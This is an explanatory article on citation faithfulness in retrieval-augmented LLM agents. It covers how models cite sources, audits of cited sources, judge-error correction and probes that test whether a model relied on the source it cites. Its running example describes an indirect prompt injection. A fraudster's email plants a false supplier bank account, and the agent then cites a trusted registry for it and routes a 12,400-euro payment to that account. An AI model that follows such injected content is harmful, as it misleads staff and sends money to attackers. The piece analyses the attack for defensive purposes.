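# Citation faithfulness and tool permissions in retrieval-augmented LLM agents

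## How a retrieval-augmented agent cites sources and calls tools

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by producing the next token (a word or a piece of one), appending it to the input and repeating. Its training text ends at some date and contains nothing about one company's suppliers or this morning's email. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for material on the question and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) dates the name to 2020, when Facebook introduced it for tasks that depend heavily on outside knowledge. Many RAG systems also attach citations so that readers can look up where a statement came from.

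An agent is a retrieval-augmented LLM with tools that let it act, for example by searching, reading, sending email or moving money. It works in a loop until it has finished the task. Retrieved text is anything the agent reads other than the user's request, including web pages, emails, files and the results of its own tools.

Suppose an accounts assistant at a small manufacturing firm can search two collections: the supplier registry and the accounts mailbox. The finance staff maintain the registry, which holds each supplier's address and bank account. Anyone, inside or outside the firm, can send email to the mailbox. The assistant answers with citations, and it can send email and make payments. An employee asks it for the bank details of a supplier, Halden Paper, whose account in the registry ends in 4417. Later she tells it to pay Halden's invoice for 12,400 euros.

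### From the question to the context

In plain generation, a model turns an input $x$ into an output $y = f(x)$. RAG adds a function that searches an outside collection and returns results $z$, so the output becomes $y = f(x, z)$. Anyone who can influence $z$ therefore has some influence over $y$.

The agent first searches for passages relevant to the question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into 100-token passages, retrieved the 30 with the highest keyword-match scores for each question, reordered them with a second ranking model, and gave the top five to the language model. Scores like these measure how well a passage fits the question, but not who wrote it or why. If the accounts assistant searches for Halden's bank details, it might retrieve the registry entry and three recent emails. An outsider's email about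 those details would also fit the question very well, so it could be among the results.

The software then has to get this material into the model. Cheng and colleagues list three ways to do this: join it to the question as text, mix it into the model's internal states, or use it to adjust the scores of candidate tokens at the output. The accounts assistant uses the first, which is the simplest. The result is one long document, called the context, that contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the employee's question and the retrieved passages, which are numbered so that the answer can refer to them.

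### Where the citation marker comes from

In many current systems, the model generates citation markers as part of the text of its answer. The developer instructs the model to put a bracketed number after each claim taken from a document. After writing an account number, for example, the model continues with either an opening bracket to start a citation or a full stop.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, measured this competition inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their quantity $D$ was the model's raw score for the opening bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and calculated how much of the difference in citing each part accounted for:

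$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

When a component is copied from the relevant run into the irrelevant one, a score of 1 means that it restores the whole preference for citing, and 0 means that it restores none. Individual components typically restored 10 to 30%, and none came near 100%, although corrupting certain ones removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Much of the effect started from a shallow cue, the same name appearing in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer, where one would look for a link between answering and citing, was not among the strongest influences. When the components that favour citation were scaled up by a factor of 1.2, more than 90% of missing citations returned and the accuracy of the answers barely changed.

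Van Dort and Heuss infer from this that citing may run in parallel to answering. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because they did not trace the process that produces the answer and so could not test how far the two overlap. They also worked with one 8-billion-parameter model, mostly on questions with a single document.

A system can also add citations after it has written the answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) names the two main families of method in its title. In post-hoc citation, the model drafts an answer and a second pass attaches or checks sources. In the simplest version, generate-then-retrieve, the model answers without documents and a search then looks for evidence. As a baseline of this type, *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) splits the answer and the documents into sentences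 and uses two retrieval tools, one of them a keyword ranker, to match them. Other systems let the model read documents before it answers but still choose the citations with a separate search. Wallat and colleagues call both arrangements unfaithful by design, because the search that selects the source played no part in writing the answer.

Some post-hoc methods do use evidence of how the model produced the answer, tracing sources through its hidden states or attention patterns. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) notes that this gives fine-grained results but requires a second stage of computation. ReClaim, a generation-time method, constrains the model's choice of tokens so that a citation follows every claim, with one trained model for the claims and another for the evidence. Some products are hard to place in either family. Cohere's Command R+, which Wallat and colleagues tested, first predicts which documents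 are relevant, then which to cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it with them.

In a comparison of eight methods on four datasets, Saxena and colleagues mostly favored post-hoc citation. On ALCE, a set of open-domain questions, the advanced post-hoc method included 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for the advanced generation-time method. Two library experts judged that 78% of post-hoc answers properly backed every claim, compared with 69% of generation-time answers. These measures all compare a citation with a reference list or with the text of the source, so a method could do well on all of them even if the cited documents had no effect on its answers.

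### Existence, support and reliance

An employee who reads "account ending 4417" with a citation to a registry entry may want to know whether the entry exists (existence), whether it contains the number (support), and whether the model took the number from it (reliance). Each question needs a different check.

Existence, meaning that the cited source is real, is the easiest to check. Models without a retrieval component often invented titles and authors or gave broken links, which a reader can discover by trying to open the source. Support, called citation correctness in the research literature, means that the source contains evidence for the claim. Reliance means that the source causally influenced the claim, and a reader cannot check this by opening any source.

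Wallat and colleagues put the pieces into one definition. Let $s$ be a statement that the model has generated and $A$ the set of documents retrieved as context. The pair $(s, a_j)$ is a faithful citation if

- $a_j$ is in $A$,
- $a_j$ supports $s$, and
- $a_j$ causally influenced $s$.

The condition on $A$ requires more than existence. If the search failed to fetch an existing registry entry, that entry cannot be the faithful source of anything in the answer.

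Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?", with two documents in the context. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. The citation is faithful if the model used document 1 to produce the answer. But practically every language model has the capital of Germany in its training data, so the model may produce "Berlin" from there and then cite document 1 because it agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer on the screen is identical in both cases. Attaching a suitable-looking source to a claim the model has already produced is called post-rationalization, and their experiments suggest that it is common. The same shallow matching can also cause a visible error, when the model cites document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin". A citation can also be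 faithful but incorrect, when the document shaped the answer but does not contain the statement.

Whether the model relied on the source it cites matters even when the source supports the claim, though it matters little to a reader who opens every source and understands it. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law or medicine are complex enough to make support hard to judge, so readers treat the citation as evidence of where the answer came from. With the accounts assistant, knowing which source it relied on also lets the firm identify which text determined the account number, and therefore who was in a position to change it.

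None of the three conditions requires the answer to be true. If a model accurately repeats a false claim from a document and cites that document, the citation can be faithful even though the answer is wrong.

### The tool call

To make the payment the employee asks for, the model must call a tool. The developer has given the model the name of a payment tool and the arguments it takes, which are a payee, an account and an amount. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." It emits a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The developer's software carries out the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then either makes another request or writes its final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange.

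Searching the mailbox is itself a tool call, so the agent may repeat this loop several times in one task. Each round adds retrieved text to the context, and the model generates its next request from the entire context.

Ordinary software can refuse a model's request before the tool runs, which makes this step important for security. Who controls the step depends on the tool. The accounts assistant's payment tool runs in the firm's own software, but Anthropic runs web search and web fetching on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished before the developer's program sees the response.

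### One stream of text

By the time of the payment, the context contains text from the developer, the employee, the finance staff who maintain the registry, and anyone who has recently written to the accounts mailbox. These people have very different authority over the firm's money. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares a manager's request to transfer funds, which is routine, with a stranger's, which could be catastrophic. People act on such requests according to who is asking, but the model receives all of them as a single stream of tokens.

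Special markers show which parts of the text come from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model how to rank these sources. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information rather than instructions. In Anthropic's API, the results of client-run tools are returned inside a user message, in blocks of their own type. But these labels are only more input to the model, and Ye and colleagues found that models infer a passage's role largely from its style, which overrides the label when the two conflict. They also cite earlier experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

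In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will retrieve, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider without direct access to the system can reach it through material it is likely to read, such as a web page or social media post that a search will turn up, or an email sent to the assistant's inbox.

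Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by preventing the database engine from interpreting the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because they don't handle data and instructions separately and only predict the next token from everything so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the vulnerability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering measures that don't provide a hard security boundary.

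A model may still refuse a particular malicious instruction, and Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations. The model may identify the passage containing the instruction as tool output and treat it as data, which would protect against any wording. Or the passage may resemble attacks in the model's training data, which protects only until someone words an attack differently. They think the evidence mostly supports the second explanation, since human attackers keep succeeding against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

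Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the same weakness at the level of the surrounding system. Text from the environment is an agent's least trusted source of instructions, ranking below the developer, operator and user. Yet according to Chu, most agents feed tool outputs back into the context without explicitly marking how far to trust them, and so treat that text as if it had authority.

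### What one hostile email could do

Suppose a fraudster emails the accounts mailbox in Halden's name and gives a new bank account ending in 9082. When the employee asks for Halden's bank details, the search returns both the registry entry and the email.

The first possible harm is a false answer with a credible citation. The assistant replies with the account ending in 9082 and cites the supplier registry. The registry entry exists and was in the context, but it does not support the number, so the citation fails Wallat's definition. An employee who trusts the registry and does not open it would not notice the error. If an attacker causes the misattribution, it is citation laundering, in which a false claim planted in one source is attributed to another, trusted source. If citation relies on matching names, as van Dort and Heuss found in their small model, the assistant is likely to cite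 an entry headed "Halden Paper" wherever the number came from.

The assistant might instead cite the email. That citation could satisfy all three conditions, and the answer would be just as false. But the employee could at least see that the bank details came from an email and call the supplier to check them.

Both versions can work without an injected instruction, since a false statement is enough if the model prefers the newer account to the older one. With an injected instruction, the fraudster can attempt more. Greshake and colleagues describe injected text that makes a model misrepresent other people's documents, hide particular sources from the user, or call tools.

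The other harm is a wrong payment. The employee tells the assistant to pay the invoice, and the model emits a call to the payment tool for 12,400 euros to Halden Paper, at an account ending in 9082. The payee and amount are the ones she meant, but the account number comes from the stranger. In the format Anthropic describes, a tool call contains a tool name and arguments but no record of where each argument came from, so the firm's software executes this call like any other unless someone has added a further check. An injected instruction could also trigger a payment that nobody requested. According to David C, the most damage an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, which for this assistant means the firm's bank account and outgoing mail.

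Either harm can occur without the other. The assistant may quote the registry's number correctly in its answer and still put the email's number into the payment call, because it generates the call separately from a context that contains both numbers. An employee who had already confirmed that the answer matched the registry would have little reason to check the number again.

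## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claims

An auditor can check whether cited sources exist and support the claims using only the answer and those sources. Testing reliance is harder because it requires running the model again with altered sources. For the accounts assistant, the auditor opens the registry entry and looks for the account number, which may take a minute. Most published audits deal with deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with dozens of citations. Checking these reports requires a fixed procedure.

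### From an answer to a set of verdicts

The auditor starts by splitting the answer into claims. "Halden Paper is in Ghent and gives 30 days' credit" contains two, and the cited source may support only the first. Some auditors use a language model for the splitting. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program that reads the report's formatting, cuts the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often use one citation for a whole passage, but the rule can also attach a source to sentences that have nothing to do with it.

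Mistakes in splitting text into claims affect the results. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports that, in an audit of biomedical agents, a bug had reduced about 11% of the extracted claims to bare reference fragments. The judge marked these fragments as unsupported because they contained no claim to assess, so Jeong had to extract and judge those claims again.

The next step is to resolve each citation by fetching the page its link or identifier points to. A failed request does not prove that the page is missing. Jeong initially recorded temporary failures, caused by limits on how often software may query a database, as missing papers, which overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did not count "access forbidden" errors as failures, because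 many academic publishers block automated visitors. When they opened 383 such links in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites. For links that did fail, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, for a copy showing that the page once existed. If they found none, they counted the link as invented.

The auditor then confirms that the link leads to the work named in the answer. In one of Jeong's examples, a model's answer put a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy at about 91% and gave a PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main index of biomedical literature. The number belonged to a real ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the trial name was correct, so only the identifier was wrong. Checking only whether the link opens would miss this error, but comparing the linked article's title with the work named in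 the answer would catch it.

Once the auditor has the right document, the judge needs the passage that bears on the claim. Jeong's judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed evidence deeper in the papers, but rechecking 149 citations against the full text gave nearly the same failure rate. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not extract about 15% of the pages in their audit because of paywalls and errors, and left them out of the calculations that needed the text. An auditor should record such citations as unchecked.

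The judge decides whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. If the passage does not support the claim, searching the agent's other retrieved documents shows the type of error. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim misattributed if another retrieved document supports it and fabricated if none does. A misattributed claim may need only a new citation, but it can also be a sign of citation laundering.

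The last step is to record the claims that have no citation. Otherwise, an agent that cited a source for one easy claim and none for twenty others would get a perfect score.

### Citation precision and recall

Two ratios summarise the verdicts. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that have adequate support from their own citations:

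$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supporting citations}}{\text{all citations}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims with support from their citations}}{\text{all claims that need a source}}$$

Suppose the accounts assistant writes a supplier profile with 8 claims and 10 citations, and the auditor reaches these verdicts:

| Claims | Citations | Supporting citations | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
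| 1 and 2 (two citations each) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 (one each) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 (two) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 7 (one each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Precision is 7/10, or 70%, and recall is 5/8, or 62.5%. Claim 8 lowers only recall, while the wrong citation on claim 5 lowers only precision because the other citation is enough to support the claim.

The same answer and sources can also score differently depending on rules that the auditor has to fix in advance. Suppose claim 2 is the sentence about Ghent and 30 days' credit, and the registry confirms the address while a contract confirms the credit terms. The table counts both citations as supporting because together they cover the claim. If each source had to support the whole sentence alone, precision would fall to 5/10 and recall to 4/8. Splitting the sentence into two claims would leave precision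 at 7/10 and raise recall to 6/9.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use a related pair of measures. They build one table $C$ that marks which statements cite which sources, and another table $F$ that marks which sources actually support which statements. Multiplying the tables cell by cell and adding up the result gives the number of accurate citations:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum C} \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum F}$$

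Accuracy is the same as precision if each source is judged alone. Thoroughness is stricter than recall because every supporting source the answer failed to cite counts against it, even when the claim already cites another source that supports it. If the source supported the claim in 14 of the supplier profile's claim-source pairs, and the answer cited 7 of those pairs, thoroughness would be 50%.

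### Entailment models, LLM judges and experts

The judge that needs the least compute is an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Zhan and colleagues ran one before turning to an LLM. The combination reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a set of short claims checked against Wikipedia, but 87.3% on SciFact-Open, which contains scientific claims. For citation quality more broadly, Rao and colleagues report that scores from an entailment-based metric correlated with human ratings at only 0.22, compared with 0.73 for a newer method called CiteEval. That comparison is probably a little unfair to entailment models, since CiteEval also covers factors such as source credibility.

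An LLM judge reads the source and the claim and gives a verdict, usually with reasons. It can combine evidence from different parts of a document, but it often disagrees with people. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 100 verdicts and found a correlation of 0.62. Jeong used two judges from different developers, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the two judges was 0.755. When a person without medical training labelled 50 citations, their kappa was 0.29 with GLM and 0.51 with Opus. The person found 6 citations that did not support their claims, while Opus found 11 and GLM found 18.

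It is unclear whether the LLM judges were too strict or the person accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim. The sample also contained an unusually high share of disputed cases, which lowers agreement. Still, the results show that two LLM judges can agree well with each other and both be wrong, so a second model cannot replace labels from people who know the subject.

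Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found in *DeepFact* (2026) that specialists make mistakes too. They recruited PhD-level researchers and let each choose three reports on questions from their own field. The researchers had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the 143 correctly, whereas calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. These figures imply that they missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors.

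The specialists did much better as reviewers. Over three further rounds, they read the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong AI checkers and decided whether to change their own labels. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the checker led them to correct their labels on 22% of the test claims and misled them on 3%. Some of the later gain may have come from seeing the same claims again.

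The 60.8% comes from Huang and colleagues' test of whether claims were true according to the wider scientific literature, which can take hours per claim. It does not measure human accuracy at checking citations, because deciding whether one cited page contains one statement is usually easier. Still, the result is a reason to include some citations with known answers among those that human reviewers check, because otherwise nobody would know how many errors the reviewers miss.

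### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes can bias the measured support rate in either direction. Sensitivity is the share of supporting citations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupporting citations that it rejects. If $\pi$ is the true support rate, the observed rate $p$ consists of correct acceptances plus false ones:

$$p = \text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)$$

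Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity accepts 70% of the citations in a large sample, the share that actually support their claims is $(0.70 + 0.60 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.60 - 1) = 0.30/0.50$, or 60%. Out of every 100 citations, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 that support their claims and wrongly accepts 16 of the 40 that don't, for a total of 70.

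The correction adjusts the overall rate, but it can't be used to identify the 16 bad citations among the 70 accepted. It also increases uncertainty. With 400 citations, the observed 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.50 doubles this to 9. Errors in the specificity matter even more. The corrected rate would be 50% if the specificity were 50%, and 67% if it were 70%. The sample used to measure the judge therefore needs a good number of unsupporting citations and should resemble the material under audit. People should label it without seeing the judge's verdicts.

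Checkers' error rates differ enough to change the measured share of supported claims substantially. Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 claims, and their sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from the published figures. SAFE, which compares claims with snippets from web searches, had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of about 80%. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted as a checker, had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of about 22%. The benchmark labels about 61% of the claims as supported, but SAFE would have reported 33% and GPT-Researcher 91%. Huang and colleagues explain that snippet-based checkers tend to reject a claim when their search fails, while general agents accept sources that are merely on the same topic. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of about 75%.

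### What audits of deployed systems have found

Five audits have tested citations in working systems, and their headline figures look hard to reconcile:

| Audit | What it counted | Task and systems | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Links | Research queries, 10 models | Web request and archive | 5–18% did not open; 3–13% apparently invented |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of sentence and citation | 130 research queries, 14 models | LLM reading the page | 39–77% factually accurate for the 11 commercial models |
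| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Pairs of statement and citation | 303 debate and expert questions, 9 systems | LLM reading the page | 31–79% accurate |
| Jeong | Identifiers, then their support for claims | Unsolved biomedical questions, 3 open-weight models | Two LLMs reading abstracts | 0.7% did not exist; 15.9% or 10.6% of the rest gave no support |
| Zhan and colleagues | Claims, including those made during research | 100 queries chosen to provoke errors, 6 agents | Entailment model, then LLM | 22–32% fabricated or misattributed |

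Rao and colleagues collected more than 220,000 links, but their estimate that 3–13% were invented is based on only 23,269 of them, from ten models. For another 168,021 links, from three other models answering experts' questions, they report that 4.2–9.4% did not open. They describe their estimates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. Deep research agents had a higher rate of invented links than models with ordinary web search (10.7% against 4.8%), but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, at 13.3%, accounts for the gap. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than most of the search models.

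Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two models. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

Onweller and colleagues measured how often working links lead to pages that support the claim. For the commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but factual accuracy ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. They then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

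| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, factual accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6, factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Citation accuracy fell by an average of 42 percentage points between 2 and 150 calls, although at every depth more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which the model attributes facts to the wrong sources as more sources enter the context. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more probably also writes more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but it gives developers a reason to measure citation accuracy at the search depth they use.

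In their audit of deep research systems, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise accuracy as 40–80%. Their detailed results range from 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 50.3% for Gemini's, though the text gives Gemini 40.3%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search, listed alongside these, scored only 31.4%. Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research mode made about six citations per answer and 58% were accurate, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant. The audit's ranking of systems may still be right, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

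Jeong calls a citation "wrong-paper" whenever the source exists but does not support the claim, so the 15.9% includes papers on the right subject. The term excludes citations that partly support the claim. GLM classified 37.4% of citations as fully supporting their claims and 46.7% as partly supporting them. These agents therefore have a citation precision of 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it does not, and the lower figure is below that of every commercial model in Onweller's comparison.

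Much of the disagreement between the audits probably comes from choices like this one. Onweller's judge gave no credit in uncertain cases, and the rule about earlier uncited sentences added claim-source pairs in which the source could fail to support the claim. Zhan and colleagues divided by all claims rather than all citations, and chose their queries because two other agents had done badly on them. In Jeong's results, changing only the judge lowered the failure rate from 15.9% to 10.6%. The mix of models also matters. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations and had the lowest failure rate, so weighting the three models equally would raise the average from 15.9% to about 30%.

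A firm choosing between two agents therefore learns little by comparing figures from two different audits. It would have to run both agents on the same questions, with the same judge and the same rule for partial support. These audits are also of limited use for judging an assistant like the one in the accounts department. They cover public web pages and published papers, and Onweller and colleagues note that their results exclude systems that cite a company's internal documents. A link into a supplier registry will almost always open, so the auditor should focus on checking whether the entry contains the number.

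## Testing whether the model relied on the source it cites

Suppose the accounts assistant answers that Halden Paper's account ends in 4417, and the auditor finds that number in the registry entry the assistant cited. An old invoice in the mailbox also contains the number, so the model may have taken it from there and cited the registry because the entry's heading matched. The answer would look the same either way. Published tests of reliance add words to a source, remove a source, or alter the model's internal activity.

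All of these tests compare runs, and many systems choose tokens partly at random. The auditor should turn this randomness off if the provider allows it. Otherwise, the auditor should first run the unchanged question many times to learn how often the citation changes by chance.

### Planting the claim's words in another source

In the planting probe, the tester takes an answer with citations, copies a few words of one claim into a source that the model did not cite for it, and asks the question again with everything else unchanged. The source that the model first cited still supports the claim, while the edited source has gained only a fragment. If the citation moves to the edited source, the model was probably matching words.

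Wallat and colleagues ran this probe in 2024 on the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+, using Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia pages answer. They usually planted two to four tokens, such as the name of a penguin species, in a document. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it had rated that document relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had already cited the document for something else, and 12% when the document was chosen at random.

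One model cited 57% of the planted documents under one condition. This does not measure what share of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized. Wallat and colleagues summarised the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, and later writers have stretched the figure further. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, applies it to current RAG systems in general.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe with a control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question and required it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence in its answer, added them to the end of another passage, and ran the model again. They checked whether the sentence in the new answer that best matched the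 original cited the doctored passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer and cited the plot summary.

The control is the same run without the planted words. Subtracting its citation rate shows how much the planting changed:

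$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the source} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the source} \mid \text{control})$$

On Natural Questions, the results depended on where the words went and what counted as a citation:

| Passage that received the words | What counted | Planted | Control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | Cited for that claim | 52/371 | 0/371 | +14.0 |
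| Taken from another question | Cited for that claim | 40/371 | 0/371 | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | Cited anywhere in the answer | 58/69 | 69/69 | −15.9 |
| Already cited for another sentence | Cited for that claim | 9/69 | 0/69 | +13.0 |

The raw rate in the third row could be mistaken for very widespread post-rationalization. The model cited the doctored passage in 58 of 69 answers, or 84%. But the tester had picked these passages because the answers already cited them, so the control rate was 100% and the model cited them less often after planting. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim whose words they had planted, the difference from the control rate was positive again.

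In the first row, subtracting the control changes nothing. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and with randomness off the model repeats its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage for that claim, because only such cases were selected. The missing control therefore can't explain the difference between the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found and the 14% that Khan and Bhuyan found.

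The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be compared. Command R+ is much larger, and its developer trained it to answer with citations. It could also attach several sources to one statement, so it could cite the doctored document alongside the original, while Khan and Bhuyan's format forced the planted passage to replace the original. Wallat and colleagues apparently counted only answers in which the old statement reappeared, which happened 63–70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer. This difference in counting can account for only part of the gap. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the four words came back in 60–74% of answers. If the same was true after planting, and all 52 moved citations were among those answers, the rate would rise from 14% to between 19% and 23%.

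The rate also depends on the material. It was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia, but 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers.

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which their developers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. On Natural Questions, the agents followed the planted words in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, close to the original model's 14.0%. Only one of twelve comparisons across four datasets showed a clear difference, and in that one the training seemed to have made citations less faithful. On RAGTruth, R-Search followed the planted words in 5.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the original model.

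The experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 percentage points, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions. Training could therefore have reduced the problem there by a third without the experiment reliably detecting it. The agents were also given five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves. The results rule out a large improvement under these conditions, but one would have been surprising anyway because the rewards never depended on citing the right passage.

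It is less clear whether a moved citation shows that the original one was unfaithful. In the Ledger case, the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article in the first run, cited it faithfully, and been misled only in the second. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer. Khan and Bhuyan note that the doctored passage now contains some of the claim's words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They have not checked by hand how often that applies. Their control also adds no text to the passage, so it can't show whether four unrelated words would have had some effect.

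A citation that stays in place does not prove reliance either. A model could answer from memory, then carefully compare all the passages and cite the best one, and the probe would not detect it. The 14% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on post-rationalization. It does show how easily a few words can change this model's citations, which matters for a mailbox that outsiders can write to.

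### Removing sources one at a time

Deleting a source tests its effect on the answer, not on the citation. If the model took the account number from the registry entry, removing the entry should make that number less likely. The tester runs the question once with all the sources and then once with each source removed, so three sources require four runs.

Looking only at whether the final answer changes would miss smaller effects, for example if the model's confidence in the number fell from 99% to 60%. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, a paper about citation laundering, therefore compares probabilities. Let $Q$ be the question, $S$ the set of sources, and $p$ the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. The influence of source $i$ is

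$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $p$ and $r$, it is $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{r(y)}$, which is zero if they are identical. Guo sums it over the answer's tokens, excluding citation markers, because the test is about what determined the content.

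If the answer cites source $b$, the causal citation gap is the influence of the most influential source minus that of the cited one:

$$\text{CCG} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

Suppose the context contains the registry entry with 4417, the fraudster's email with 9082, and a delivery note with no bank details. The assistant answers 9082 and cites the registry. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the account number as a single choice, with these invented probabilities:

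| Sources in the context | 9082 | 4417 | Other | Influence of the missing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Without the registry entry | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Without the email | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.85 |
| Without the delivery note | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

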